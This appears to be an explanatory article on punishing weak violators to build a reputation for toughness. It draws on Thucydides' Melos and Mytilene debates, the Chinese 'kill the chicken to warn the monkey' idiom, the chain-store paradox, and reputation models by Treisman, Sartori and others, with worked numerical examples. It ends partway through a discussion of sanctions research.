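# Punishing weak violators to build a reputation for toughness

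## What does it mean to make an example of a weak violator?

A ruler, state or firm imposes exemplary punishment more for its effect on onlookers than for its effect on the target. The target is often small and easy to punish, while the enforcer worries more about bigger parties. The classic ancient case is the Athenian conquest of Melos, a small Aegean island, in 416 BC. The same reasoning appears today in debates over American sanctions on small Chinese banks and oil refiners. It would also matter to any international agreement on artificial intelligence that a major power might want to break.

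### Melos and Mytilene

Athens at the time ruled an empire of tribute-paying cities, many of them on islands, and its great rival was Sparta. Melos, a Spartan colony, had refused to submit to Athens. It stayed neutral at first and became openly hostile only after the Athenians plundered its land. In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides presents the talks before the siege as a dialogue. Earlier in the work, he recounts a debate in which Athenians disagreed about whether frightening examples work at all.

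In the translation of Thucydides that Fordham University publishes online, the Melians asked to be friends of Athens and allies of neither side. The Athenian envoys refused, because Melian friendship "will be an argument to our subjects of our weakness". Athens had sent thirty-eight ships, and about half of the heavy infantry came from allies and islanders, so some of the people it wanted to impress were in the army.

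According to the Athenian envoys, the subject cities believed that places stayed independent only by being strong, and that Athens left them alone out of fear. Melos was a weak island and Athens was the leading sea power, so if even Melos could stay free, the subjects would think little of Athenian strength. The envoys said outright that the island's weakness made its submission more important.

The Melians answered that every remaining neutral would conclude that its own turn was coming and become an enemy of Athens. The Athenian envoys replied that they were not very worried about neutrals on the mainland. They worried more about independent islanders and resentful subjects, who might do something rash. They wanted to deter these two groups and were willing to alienate other neutrals to do it.

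The siege was harder than the confident envoys had suggested. The Melians twice captured part of the Athenian lines, Athens had to send reinforcements, and the town surrendered only in the winter, after treachery inside the walls. The Athenians killed the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and later settled five hundred colonists on the island.

In a passage that Hanover College reproduces, Thucydides explains that he made his speakers say what he thought each occasion demanded, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they really said. The dialogue is therefore not a transcript. It is good evidence that a well-informed Athenian found this reasoning plausible, but weaker evidence of what motivated the generals.

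The earlier debate was about Mytilene, a city on Lesbos that revolted against Athens in 428 BC although it had more freedom than most Athenian allies. After the city fell, the Athenian assembly voted to kill all its adult men and enslave the women and children. The next day many citizens regretted the vote, and the assembly met again. The politician Cleon urged it to uphold the vote and "teach your other allies by a striking example" that the penalty for rebellion was death.

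Diodotus, who spoke against Cleon, argued that Cleon's policy would be bad for the empire and that Athens should not rely on the death penalty. He made no plea for mercy. Under the existing practice, he said, a rebel city that saw it was losing would surrender while it could still refund the cost of the war and pay tribute afterwards. If rebels faced death whether they surrendered early or late, every future rebel city would prepare better and hold out to the end. Athens would then pay for a long siege and win a ruined town that yielded no revenue.

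In most cities, the common people favoured Athens and the wealthy few led the revolts. At Mytilene, the common people had handed over the city as soon as they got weapons. Diodotus also argued that if Athens killed them along with the ringleaders, common people elsewhere would learn that loyalty would not protect them, and would side with the next revolt. He wanted Athens to watch its subjects closely before they rose, and afterwards to hold as few people responsible as possible. The assembly sided with him (Treisman, in *Rational Appeasement*, 2004). Eleven years later, Athens gave Melos the punishment Cleon had wanted for Mytilene.

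Neither city fits the description of a weak violator perfectly. Mytilene had plainly broken its obligations but was a considerable power, while Melos was weak but had broken no rule except the Athenian expectation that islands should obey the strongest navy.

### The chicken and the monkey

Chinese has a standard phrase for this practice, 殺雞儆猴 (*shā jī jǐng hóu*), "kill the chicken to warn the monkey". In the folk tale behind it (Taipei Times, 2016), a street performer had a trained monkey that would not obey. He bought a live chicken at the market, and the next time the monkey misbehaved during a show, he killed the chicken in front of it. The monkey obeyed from then on.

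The chicken in this tale had not refused an order or broken any other rule. The performer chose it because it was cheap, and he could hardly kill the monkey, since he lived off its tricks. Many enforcers are in a similar position because they would lose the most by hurting the party whose conduct they most want to change.

5000yan's *杀鸡骇猴 (Kill the Chicken to Scare the Monkey)* names *Officialdom Unmasked*, Li Baojia's satirical novel from the last years of the Qing dynasty, as the source of the phrase. In chapter 53 of the Chinese text at Project Gutenberg, a viceroy who bullies his subordinates and is terrified of foreigners has had one of his soldiers executed, by bad luck right beside a foreign consul's residence. The consul arrives in a fury. The viceroy thinks for a moment and says that the soldier belonged to the Boxers, the anti-foreign movement that had recently besieged the legations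 in Beijing. The consul asks why he was killed there. The viceroy thinks again and says he chose the spot to frighten other Boxers, quoting the common saying "kill the chicken to frighten the monkey." The consul laughs and congratulates him, and the viceroy goes back inside to wipe off the sweat.

Li's viceroy calls the phrase a common saying, so it must be older than the book. He had no audience in mind when he ordered the execution, and he claimed afterwards that he had meant it as an example because that sounded better than the truth. Real officials can do the same, so a government's statement that it punished someone to send a message doesn't prove that this was the reason.

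The idea of punishing one person to warn many is far older. In the *Six Secret Teachings*, a military treatise usually dated to the Warring States period (roughly the fifth to third centuries BC), a king asks his adviser how to do this. The adviser answers, in the Chinese Text Project's *賞罰* ("Rewards and Punishments"), that rewards must be dependable and punishments certain. If people can see and hear that they are, even those out of sight will change their behaviour. He says nothing about choosing a weak target. Another formula, "kill one to benefit a hundred", comes from the official history of the Northern Zhou dynasty, and the passage quoted in Taiwan's Ministry of Education's *殺一利百* reserves it for deeply wicked and cunning offenders. In these two texts, the example deters because punishment is certain or because the offender is notorious. Killing the chicken has neither advantage,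 and it is unclear whether the performer's trick would work on an audience more intelligent than a monkey.

### Sender, target and observer

In a modern example from China, the online retailer Pinduoduo (PDD) sued a former employee whom it accused of breaching her non-compete agreement by joining a competitor. According to Sinica Podcast's *‘Killing the chickens to warn the monkeys’*, she had worked at the company for only eight months, in an entry-level job on a relatively low salary. The article treats the suit as a warning to PDD's employees.

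PDD is the *sender*, the party that imposes the punishment, and the former employee is the *target*. The *observers* are the rest of the staff. Presumably the company cares most about senior engineers and managers, who know things a competitor would pay for.

Suing brings PDD legal fees, bad press and perhaps the loss of some recruits, which together make up the *cost to the sender*. PDD's *resolve* is the highest such cost it would accept to enforce the agreement. Resolve differs from strength, since a rich company may be able to fight a long case against a former vice-president and still not think it worth the trouble. Employees cannot see resolve directly, so they guess at it from what the company has done before, and the belief they form is its *reputation for resolve*. If the suit discourages people other than its target from violating their agreements, it has produced *general deterrence*.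 Suing the junior employee while ignoring a vice-president who had done the same thing would be *selective enforcement*.

A sender may punish to warn others, to change the target's behavior, or to weaken the target so that it can do less harm whatever its intentions. Athens had all three aims at Melos. Its envoys first tried to change the Melians' conduct by offering to let them keep their land if they paid tribute. When that failed, Athens destroyed Melos as an independent community. Throughout, the envoys were thinking about what the subject cities would conclude.

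The aims matter because they predict different behaviour. A sender that wants to change the target's conduct should say what it wants and stop once it gets it. One that wants to weaken its opponents has reason to start with the most capable of them, and it gains nothing from publicity. One that wants to warn others needs publicity, and the target's own importance hardly matters. The PDD suit looks like a warning, since an entry-level worker with eight months' experience can have taken little of value to a competitor. But this isn't conclusive, because a company that files every case it expects to win cheaply would also have sued her, even if it had no interest in warning others.

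The aims can also conflict. Diodotus's main argument was that a punishment harsh enough to terrify onlookers leaves neither the target nor the next one with a reason to give in.

### The chain store

Treisman traces modern theory about reputations for toughness to the "chain-store paradox", which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in, say, twenty towns. In each town, one after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the store can share the market or start a price war. A price war hurts both, and in any single town the store does better by sharing. Common sense suggests that it should fight the first rival or two anyway, to scare off the others.

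Selten showed that fighting early rivals to deter later ones makes no sense if everyone knows the store's interests and the number of towns. In the twentieth and last town, no rivals remain to deter, so the store will share the market, and the rival, knowing this, will open a shop. In the nineteenth, the store's only reason to fight would be to deter the twentieth rival, who will open anyway, so it shares there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every rival opens a shop and the store never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he saw that a real store would fight.

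In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, solved this problem by supposing that the rivals are not quite sure what kind of store they face. There is a small chance that it is a tough one, which enjoys price wars. If an ordinary store shares the first market, it reveals that it is ordinary, since a tough store would have fought, and all the later rivals will open. If it fights, it loses money in one town but keeps the rivals unsure, which protects its profits in the towns still to come. So early in the game an ordinary store fights just as a tough one would. Game theorists call this *pooling*, which means that different kinds of sender act alike, so the act does not reveal which kind it is. Towards the end, when few towns remain to protect, the bluff is no longer worth the money it loses.

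This has obvious appeal as an account of Athens and its subjects, and Treisman says such reasoning has enormously influenced both theorists and practitioners of international politics. But he thinks it overlooks a crucial constraint, states' limited resources. In his model, a central power faces two challengers in turn. If fighting the first would weaken the centre enough, the fight itself leads the second to attack. Even a resolute centre may then do better to let the first challenger go, and observers who understand its position will not mistake this for timidity. He argues that imperial Britain slowed its own decline by choosing where to concede, while Spain under Philip IV sped up its decline by trying to defend its reputation regardless of the losses. In another version of the model, the centre can adjust its demands to each challenger. It then demands less of those who would lose little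 by fighting, even after fighting an earlier challenger to show resolve.

An actor with limited resources could fight the violators who are easiest to fight and hope that everyone notices. The basic chain-store model doesn't show whether this would work, because every rival in it is the same size. A price war costs the store as much in the first town as in the second, so a store that fights once has shown that it will pay what a price war costs in any town. Treisman's benchmark version also gives both challengers the same stake and the same cost of fighting. Alt, Calvert and Humes (1988), in *Reputation and Hegemonic Stability*, built a reputation model with actors of different sizes and illustrated it with the oil exporters' cartel OPEC.

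When violators differ in size, only part of the Athenian envoys' argument holds. They had a point that sparing a weak violator looks bad, because a sender that won't accept a small loss is unlikely to accept a large one. But punishing a weak violator need not impress a strong one, since a sender willing to lose only a little and a sender willing to lose a lot would both do it. How much an observer can still learn from the punishment depends on what it believed beforehand.

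Two questions remain about how people behave. The first is whether senders pick weak targets to influence the audience, or because those targets are easy to punish, guilty, or happen to be next on the list. The second is whether the audience believes the message, especially the strong observers it is meant to reach.

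## How much should an observer learn from a cheap punishment?

Suppose a government bans some kind of trade, and two firms, one small and one large, might break the ban. The government would lose 5 units by punishing the small firm and 80 by punishing the large one, which has powerful friends. The government has just caught the small firm, and the large firm is watching. It wants to know whether the government would accept a loss of 80 to punish it, and whether the small firm's treatment would help predict that.

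This example is only an illustration. Nobody has measured a government's resolve in units like these, and different starting assumptions would give different figures.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the sender punishes a violator whenever the cost is no more than its resolve. The observer cannot see the sender's resolve and thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Before the sender acts, the observer puts the chance that it would punish the large firm at 20%, because doing so would cost 80 and a fifth of the range lies above that.

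The sender then punishes the small firm, and the observer learns that the sender's resolve is at least 5. The remaining range is 95 wide, and 20 of it lies above 80, so the chance that the sender's resolve is above 80 becomes 20/95, or about 21%. If punishing the first target had required a resolve of 50, the observer could have ruled out half the original range, and the chance would have risen to 20/50, or 40%.

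Punishing a target that costs c (where c is no more than 80) brings the observer's estimate of the chance that the sender would punish the large firm to 20/(100 − c). The sender would have to punish a target costing more than 60 to persuade the observer that it is more likely than not to punish the large firm. Bringing the chance to 90% would require a target costing nearly 78, which is almost as much as punishing the large firm would cost.

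If the sender spares the small firm, the sender's resolve must be below 5, so the chance that it would accept a loss of 80 drops from 20% to zero. Punishing the small firm would have raised that chance by only one percentage point.

This asymmetry arises because the observer expected the punishment. Suppose there are a hundred senders, with their resolve spread evenly over the range. Ninety-five of them punish the small firm, but seventy-five of those would back down against the large one. Because nearly all senders punish the small firm, the observer learns little about a sender's resolve from seeing it do so. Only five would spare the small firm, and none of those five would take on the large one.

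The gain and the loss are also linked, because the observer's possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average to its current estimate. Here, 95% of 21.05% plus 5% of zero comes to 20%. If the observer expected a nearly certain event to raise its estimate by much, it should have raised the estimate already.

Repeating the punishment teaches an observer nothing more. A sender whose resolve is at least 5 will punish every violator that costs 5 to punish, so after ten small firms the chance is still 21%. It would rise only if the sender added up the costs and treated ten small cases at once as one case costing 50.

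Raising the chance of punishment by one percentage point will rarely change anyone's conduct. Suppose punishment would cost the large firm 100. The firm breaks the ban if it expects to gain more than 20 when the chance of punishment is 20%, or more than 21 when the chance is 21%. Punishing the small firm therefore stops the large one only if the large firm's expected gain is between 20 and 21. After a punishment that cost the sender 50, the large firm would obey for any expected gain up to 40.

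### Bluffing

So far the sender has punished only when the case itself was worth the cost. Now suppose that looking tough to observers is also worth 10 to the sender. It will then punish whenever the cost is no more than 10 above its resolve. Even a sender with no resolve now punishes the small firm, since that costs only 5. Because all senders punish the small firm (they are pooling), the observer's estimate stays at 20%.

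At the middle target, which costs 50 to punish, a sender needs a resolve of only 40 to go ahead. The observer can therefore rule out only the bottom 40 units of the range instead of 50, and the chance that the sender will punish the large firm rises to 20/60, or 33%, instead of 40%. The large firm is the last violator in the example, so the sender has no reason to protect its reputation there and acts on its real resolve. The table adds two more targets, calculated the same way.

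| Cost of punishing the first target | Chance of punishing the large firm afterwards, without bluffing | Same chance, if reputation is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 20% |
| 20 | 25% | 22% |
| 50 | 40% | 33% |
| 70 | 67% | 50% |

An irresolute sender that bluffs by punishing the small firm loses 5, but observers still put the chance that it is resolute at 20%. If it had spared the firm, they would have put that chance at zero. So a sender can have a good reason to carry out a punishment even when observers learn nothing from it.

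Observers also have reason to discount the actions of a sender that obviously cares about its audience. But if the sender expected to face other violators after the large firm, the same concern would make it tougher on the large firm too. It would again accept a loss of up to 10 more than its resolve, so any sender with a resolve of 70 or more would punish the large firm. The chance of that would be 30%, and the small firm's punishment would not change it.

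The fixed value of 10 is a simplification. In the 1982 solutions to the chain-store paradox, a reputation is worth more when more rivals are still to come, and with enough of them an ordinary store deters every early rival. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) changes one assumption: rivals also receive outside news about what kind of store they face. This news erodes any reputation the store builds, so the store has less reason to build one. Even a very patient store with a very long future then achieves full deterrence only if a price war costs it less than a certain threshold. Governments can seldom hide as much as the store in the original game, because their budgets are public, their ministers disagree in front of reporters, and rivals spy on them. A bluff that requires a large sacrifice may therefore not be worth keeping up, and observers learn little from one that requires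 only a small sacrifice.

### Does resolve carry over from small targets to large ones?

The example treats resolve as a single number that applies to every violator. In a real government, a regulator may punish small firms because he enjoys it, while different people decide what to do about large ones. If the government's resolve toward small firms were completely unrelated to its resolve toward large ones, the observer should ignore the small firm's case and keep the estimate at 20% whether the government punished the firm or let it go.

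Some scholars of international relations take roughly this view, holding that states judge each new threat by the power and interests involved at the time and pay little attention to past conduct. Sartori (2016) replies in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* that part of a state's resolve carries over from one dispute to the next. Hidden military capabilities, for instance, tend to last, while public support for a war can vanish between disputes. Rivals cannot see all of this, so they can still learn something from past conduct.

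To add partial persistence to the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the sender's resolve toward the large firm is the same as its resolve toward the small one, and a 50% chance that the two are unrelated. Punishing the small firm then raises the estimate to about 20.5%, and sparing it lowers the estimate to 10%. Sparing the small firm now does half as much damage as before, and punishing it gains almost nothing.

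In Sartori's own model, two states have two disputes in succession. In each, a challenger offers the defender a share of something valuable, and the defender either accepts or goes to war. Suppose the prize is worth 100, an irresolute defender will accept 40, and a resolute one will accept no less than 85. (These figures are also illustrative.) In the second dispute, a challenger who offers 85 keeps 15 for certain. One who offers 40 keeps 60 if the defender is irresolute, and otherwise gets a war that is worth nothing to it. Offering 85 is better only if the chance that the defender is resolute is above 75%. If the defender showed itself resolute by fighting in the first dispute, that chance is the probability that its resolve has lasted. So fighting earns the defender a better offer only if resolve lasts more than 75% of the time. If it lasts less often than that, the challenger still offers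 40, even though it has learned something from the first dispute.

Above the threshold, more persistence makes reputations less likely to form. The longer an irresolute defender expects to stay irresolute, the more it gains from a false reputation, and the more the challenger must concede to get it to settle and reveal that it is irresolute. At some point the challenger stops making offers that only an irresolute defender would accept, so the two kinds of defender become indistinguishable. Sartori concludes that reputations form most readily when resolve is moderately persistent.

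Her result about stakes is the most relevant to punishing the weak to frighten the strong. If both sides expect a much larger dispute to follow, a reputation becomes so valuable that even an irresolute defender stands firm in the small one, so standing firm is not evidence of resolve. She applies this to the Korean War, arguing that if American leaders already expected crises in Europe, fighting in Korea was unlikely to earn them a reputation for resolve. If the larger dispute comes as a surprise, an earlier reputation does matter, provided that resolve in small disputes is a fair guide to resolve in large ones. A sender that punishes a small violator because it expects trouble from a large one is in the first situation, so the punishment is unlikely to build its reputation.

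Sartori built her model knowing that studies had found reputations matter most in similar disputes and between the same pairs of states. She therefore presents the model as an explanation of those findings and doesn't claim that they test it.

### When a fight uses up resources

Treisman's model, in which a centre faces two local actors in turn, shows when an irresolute sender should bluff. The centre is resolute with probability p, and only the centre knows whether it is. (He calls the two kinds of centre strong and weak.) Each local actor either pays the centre an amount t or challenges it. A fight costs each side k. The payoffs in each round are as follows:

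- If the local actor pays, it loses t and the centre gains t.
- If it challenges and the centre concedes, neither gains or loses anything.
- If it challenges and a resolute centre fights, the centre takes t but pays k for the fight, so it ends up with t − k. The challenger loses t + k.
- If it challenges and an irresolute centre fights, both lose k.

In the last round, an irresolute centre always concedes, because fighting would bring it losses and no benefit. In the first round, it may fight so that the second local actor cannot tell whether it is resolute. Two conditions must hold for both resolute and irresolute centres to fight in the first round and for this to deter the second actor.

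One is that t is at least k. Otherwise even a resolute centre would concede in the last round, and the second actor would challenge whatever had happened before. The other condition comes from the second actor's choice. Since both kinds of centre fight in the first round, the second actor has learned nothing and still believes that the centre is resolute with probability p. Paying would cost it t for certain. Challenging would cost it t + k if the centre is resolute and nothing if it isn't, which is p(t + k) on average. It pays if t ≤ p(t + k), which rearranges to t ≤ kp/(1 − p). Together the conditions are:

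k ≤ t ≤ kp/(1 − p)

If p = 0.6 and k = 10, the range runs from 10 to 15. At t = 12, the second actor pays, because paying costs it 12 and challenging costs it 13.2 on average. At t = 20, it challenges, because paying costs 20 and challenging costs 18 on average. A centre that always bluffed in the first round would then have wasted its money.

The range is empty unless p is at least one half. This kind of bluff can only protect a reputation that is already good, because the second actor's belief does not change. Above the range, an irresolute centre may bluff only some of the time, with probability pk/[(1 − p)t]. At t = 30 it fights half the time. Because half of the irresolute centres would have conceded, a fight now raises the second actor's belief that the centre is resolute from 60% to 75%. As in the example of the two firms, observers learn from a fight only to the extent that some senders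 would have avoided it.

Treisman then lets fighting wear the centre down. If a resolute centre has fought once, a second fight brings it only t/α, where α is greater than 1. It will fight again only if t/α is at least k, so t must be at least αk. The second actor now expects a fight with a resolute centre to cost it only t/α + k, which makes challenging more attractive and lowers the upper limit too. The range becomes:

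αk ≤ t ≤ αkp/(α − p)

With p and k as before and α = 1.1, the range runs from 11 to 13.2. A second fight yields only about 9% less than the first, but the width of the range falls from 5 to 2.2. At α = 1.2 the two ends meet at 12, and for any larger α there is no such range. With this starting reputation, a first fight that cuts the yield of the next by more than a sixth therefore rules out the full bluff.

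Below t = 11, the centre does better by conceding to the first challenger. At t = 10.5, a resolute centre that had already fought could take only about 9.5 from a second fight that costs 10. It would not fight again, so the second actor would challenge it. If it had conceded the first time, it could still take the full 10.5 and would be willing to fight. The second actor would then pay the 10.5, because challenging would mean an average loss of 12.3. Conceding to the first challenger therefore deters the second. An irresolute centre can also concede and pass for a resolute one.

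Treisman finds that conceding can work in this way over a wider range, from 10 to 15 with these numbers. But above 11, the result depends on observers holding the strange belief that a centre that unexpectedly fights is irresolute. Treisman acknowledges that Kreps and Wilson called this kind of belief implausible. If observers instead took the unexpected fighter to be resolute, conceding would work in this way only from 10 to 11. His case for conceding is therefore solid at low stakes, but at higher stakes it requires fights to be far more exhausting than in this example.

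### Reading fights and concessions

The model implies that observers should compare what a sender did with what a resolute sender would have done in its place. A resolute sender lets a quarrel go when fighting would do it more harm than the quarrel is worth, so a sender that fights anyway need not improve its reputation. A resolute sender also concedes when a fight would be ruinous, so conceding in that case need not harm a sender's reputation. George Ball, an American official who opposed the Vietnam War, thought that fighting on despite excessive losses could even damage America's reputation by making allies doubt its judgment.

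The same result holds in the example of the two firms, where resolve is on a continuous scale. Suppose the sender spares a violator that would have cost it 95 to punish. The observer learns that the sender's resolve is below 95, and the chance that it would pay 80 to punish the large firm falls from 20% to 15/95, or about 16%. Sparing the small firm reduced that chance to zero. Treisman notes in a footnote that conceding a very costly dispute shows only that a state is not among the few that would fight over almost anything.

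However, how much a dispute matters is separate from how much punishing the violator would hurt the sender. A small violator may matter little, but punishing it may hurt the sender so little that it is still worthwhile. Irresolute senders carry out such punishments too, so the observer learns little from them. When punishing would hurt the sender more than the dispute is worth, resolute senders stay out, so the observer again learns little.

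Treisman uses the argument to assess politicians' claims. Margaret Thatcher said that failing to defend the Falklands might invite challenges in places such as Gibraltar and Belize, and he finds this reasonable because the stakes in those places looked similar. Ronald Reagan said that the United States had to defeat the Sandinistas in Nicaragua to prevent a worldwide collapse of its credibility. Treisman thinks this makes no sense if Nicaragua was a minor interest. He also finds, in a version of the model where the centre chooses how much to demand, that the more willing the next challenger is to fight, the more the centre should save its strength rather than fight the current one to build a reputation. This weakens the case for a sender to punish weak violators because it is worried about a formidable one.

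Sparing a violator can have another innocent explanation. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) studies a single challenger who starts with a small, probing attack and may follow it with a large one. The defender doesn't know whether the challenger would stop after the small attack, but it can find out by waiting before it takes on the burden of punishing. In one equilibrium of the model, every defender lets the small attack pass, and ordinary challengers stay out from the start because they believe that the large attack would bring punishment. In another, resolute defenders punish the small attack, while irresolute ones don't carry out their threats, which reveals their weakness and brings on the large attack.

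Levine and Ohanian call restraint in the first of these equilibria a sign of strength. That seems too generous, because every defender shows the same restraint, so an observer can't use it to tell them apart. Ordinary challengers stay out because of a commitment they already believed in. But the model does show that the drop to zero in the example depends on whether the observer can rule out other reasons for leniency, such as waiting for information or saving resources for a bigger case.

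### Britain and Spain

Treisman illustrates his argument with two empires. Between 1895 and 1902 Britain gave way to the United States three times. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland threatened to resist any British occupation of land claimed by both Venezuela and British Guiana, and Britain agreed to arbitration. In 1898–99 the United States threatened to abandon a treaty and build a canal across Central America, and Britain recognised its right to do so. In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt sent cavalry to settle the border between Alaska and Canada, and Britain essentially accepted the American position. At least one British newspaper, the *Saturday Review*, warned that repeatedly giving in would only bring more demands.

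Britain had more urgent uses for its forces. The Boer War took 300,000 troops at its height, and most British imperialists regarded France and Russia as the serious rivals. In 1898 a French expedition confronted a British force at Fashoda in the Sudan. The Royal Navy mobilised for war, and the French backed down. The simplest chain-store reasoning predicts instead that France would have seen the Venezuelan concession as weakness and held its ground. Treisman argues that Britain's rivals understood that the quarrels with the United States were worth little to Britain and would have been expensive to fight, so even a resolute Britain would have conceded.

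This is plausible, but Fashoda is one incident, and France could see the fleet mobilising, which was better evidence than anything that had happened in South America. The Alaskan concession came four years later, so it cannot have influenced the French decision.

Spain took the opposite course. Early in the seventeenth century the Duke of Lerma, the king's chief minister, had made peace with England, signed a truce with the Dutch rebels and arranged a marriage alliance with France. His successors thought that losing any one possession would bring down the others. In 1625, under Philip IV, the president of the Council of Finance admitted that the shortage of money was serious but insisted that reputation mattered more. Spain had sent troops to help put down a revolt in Bohemia, but the Dutch still refused to extend their truce when it ran out in 1621. Spain then intervened in a dispute over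 the succession in Mantua, in northern Italy. The campaign took money from Spain's army in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied Pernambuco in Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Catalonia and Portugal were in revolt.

Spain's fights were expensive, so by the arithmetic above they should have raised its reputation for resolve a good deal, and perhaps they did. But even if the Dutch believed that Philip would accept almost any loss in a fight, they could still attack him, because he had already spent the money and sent the soldiers to Italy.

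Treisman says that these cases are not a test of his argument, which must be judged on its logic. The model would be hard to test with such cases because fighting and conceding are often both possible equilibria at the same stakes and costs, so it can fit most behaviour after the fact. It also does not explain why Spain's leaders chose so badly, which Treisman leaves to historians.

### A dominant state and actors of different sizes

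The model of Alt and colleagues has actors of different sizes, so it comes closer than Treisman's to a sender that picks on a small target. They wanted to formalise the theory of hegemonic stability, which holds that international rules depend on a dominant state to uphold them. Some versions present that state as a benefactor and others as a bully. Alt and colleagues argue that a concern for reputation explains both, as well as the limits on what such a state can achieve.

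In Treisman's model, the centre is either resolute or irresolute for the whole game. In the model of Alt and colleagues, as Sartori points out, the dominant state's resolve is drawn afresh each time from the same underlying process, so its resolve today doesn't depend on its resolve yesterday. Observers therefore learn only a little about that process from one punishment. They would learn more from a long record, which would show how often the state finds punishment worthwhile. In the example of the two firms, by contrast, observers learned nothing from the tenth cheap punishment that they hadn't learned from the first.

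The models also differ on what follows a concession. In the case from Alt and colleagues that Treisman considers closest to Britain's situation, a dominant state that concedes to one challenger immediately faces another. Treisman notes that France did not immediately challenge Britain after the Venezuelan dispute, but he adds that Alt and colleagues never claimed to explain British history.

In their OPEC example, Saudi Arabia was the dominant producer. One could interpret the oil price collapse of 1985–86 as a show of toughness, in which the Saudis found punishment unusually cheap for the moment and used it to discipline other producers, including Britain and Norway, which were outside the cartel. Griffin and Neilson (1994), in *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards*, suggest a simpler motive. Since 1983 Saudi Arabia had been the cartel's swing producer, cutting its own output to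 hold the price up. By the summer of 1985 it was earning less in this role than it could have if every producer had just looked after itself, so it stopped. It began to punish members for excessive cheating only afterwards, tit for tat. If Griffin and Neilson are right, the collapse was poor evidence of Saudi resolve, because Saudi Arabia let the price fall to escape a loss. To use the arithmetic, observers have to know what a punishment cost the sender, and in this case economists still disagreed years later about whether it was a punishment.

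### What a cheap punishment can reveal

All the estimates so far concern the sender's resolve and assume that the observer already takes the ban seriously, which it may not. Suppose the large firm thinks there is an even chance that the government never meant to enforce the ban against anyone, and otherwise spreads its guesses from 0 to 100 as before. It then starts with only a 10% estimate of the chance that the government would punish it. When the government punishes the small firm, that estimate rises to 21%, and almost all of the increase comes from learning that the government enforces the ban at all.

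A first punishment under a new or neglected rule can therefore be informative even when it is easy to impose. Only the first punishment has this effect, however, and bluffing can undermine it here too. If a government with no intention of enforcing the ban would also punish one small firm to keep up appearances, the large firm learns nothing from seeing that punishment.

Punishing a weak violator can also show that the sender detects violations. Suppose again that everyone believes the sender is serious, and that it has a 20% chance of punishing the large firm if it catches it. If the large firm thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught, the overall chance of punishment is 10%. If the small firm used the same method of evasion, its case might persuade the large firm that the real chance of being caught is 90%. The overall chance of punishment would then be 18%, even though the large firm's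 opinion of the sender's resolve has not changed. The size of this effect depends on how similar the two violators are. A large firm may have better lawyers and more places to hide things, in which case it can learn little about its own chance of being caught from the small firm's case.

Where the sender is a coalition or an international body, observers may also doubt that it can reach a decision. A small case shows that its members can agree on the facts, choose a penalty and carry it out, but not that they would do so again when the cost is 80. Much of that cost might fall on one member that trades heavily with the violator, and that member had no reason to object when the target was small.

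Other small violators have the most to learn. In the version where the ban might be a dead letter, a second small firm initially believes it has a 47.5% chance of being punished if caught. After the first firm's punishment, it should consider punishment certain, at least while punishing it costs the government no more than punishing the first firm did. The large firm's estimate of its own chance of being punished rises from 10% to 21%.

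## Do governments choose weak targets for the sake of those watching?

Governments may punish weak targets for reasons unrelated to an audience, since doing so costs little and weak targets are more likely to give in. A government that judged each case on its own, and punished whenever the case was worth the cost, would end up punishing many more small targets than large ones. In the example of the two firms, three in four governments would punish the small firm and spare the large one even if nobody were watching.

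So a record like that doesn't show that a government wanted to frighten anyone. Better evidence would be actions a government takes only if it has observers in mind.

### Signs of a wish to warn

Publicity is the most obvious sign that a government is punishing a target to warn others, because a warning has to be public to reach them. A government that only wants the target to change may prefer to act quietly, so that the target can give in without humiliation. But governments also publicise punishments to please voters, and they have to publish the names of sanctioned companies so that banks know whom to refuse.

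Timing can also help reveal a sender's motive. A sender that wants to warn others should punish when imitation looks likely, for instance soon after several parties have begun to test a rule, while one that wants easy successes should punish whenever a case becomes easy. These motives are hard to tell apart during a wave of violations, because the sender then has more observers to worry about and more violators to punish.

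When a penalty is out of proportion to the offence, how much the sender gives up matters more here than how much the target suffers. If the penalty ruins the target and the sender loses nothing, the sender may just be harsh. In the earlier example, a sender that valued its reputation at 10 would give up as much as 10 more than the case itself was worth to it, and only a concern for observers explains the excess. Outsiders can rarely measure that excess, because they rarely know what the case was worth to the sender.

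The best way to test whether governments punish for the sake of observers is to compare cases with different numbers of likely imitators. Suppose two violators are equally weak and have done the same thing, but ten others could copy the first and nobody could copy the second. A government that cares about observers will punish the first more harshly, while one that judges each case on its own will treat them alike.

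What officials say is also some evidence of their motives, particularly if they said it in private and before they acted. Li Baojia's viceroy, by contrast, came up with his motive only when the consul asked for one.

### Who gets sanctioned

The Threat and Imposition of Sanctions dataset (TIES), one of the main collections of sanctions cases, covers 1945 to 2005. Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues report in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* that the United States was a sender in almost half of its episodes. The United States had the world's largest economy throughout those years, so every state it sanctioned had a smaller economy, whatever the motive for the sanctions.

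Lists of imposed sanctions also leave out targets that gave in to a threat. Early studies used a dataset by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues and looked only at sanctions that senders had imposed. Later scholars objected that a state that lets a threat turn into sanctions has probably already decided it can bear them. If weak states tend to give in when threatened, they will be rarer in these lists than among all the states that senders tried to coerce.

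Bapat and colleagues asked which states a government will sanction when terrorists attack it from abroad. The state where the terrorists are based may be sponsoring them, or it may be an unwilling host that cannot get rid of them. Sanctions on a sponsor reduce the help it can give the terrorists, but sanctions on an unwilling host help them by leaving it less money for police. Sponsors therefore pretend to be unwilling hosts, and the government has to guess which kind of state it is dealing with.

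In their model, the government uses a foreign state's capacity, b, to guess whether the state sponsors terrorists. Capacity runs from 1 (weak) to 2 (strong). The terrorists succeed with probability p if nobody helps or hinders them. A sponsor raises this to bp at a cost of k to itself, so sponsorship is worthwhile only if b is greater than k/p. If b is less than k/p, terrorists who attack from that state must be acting on their own, and the government imposes no sanctions. Sanctions on a sponsor lower the terrorists' chance of success by p but cost the government bφ, where φ is the basic value of trade with that state. If b is greater than p/φ, sanctions cost more than they are worth, so the government doesn't impose them even if it is sure that the state is a sponsor.

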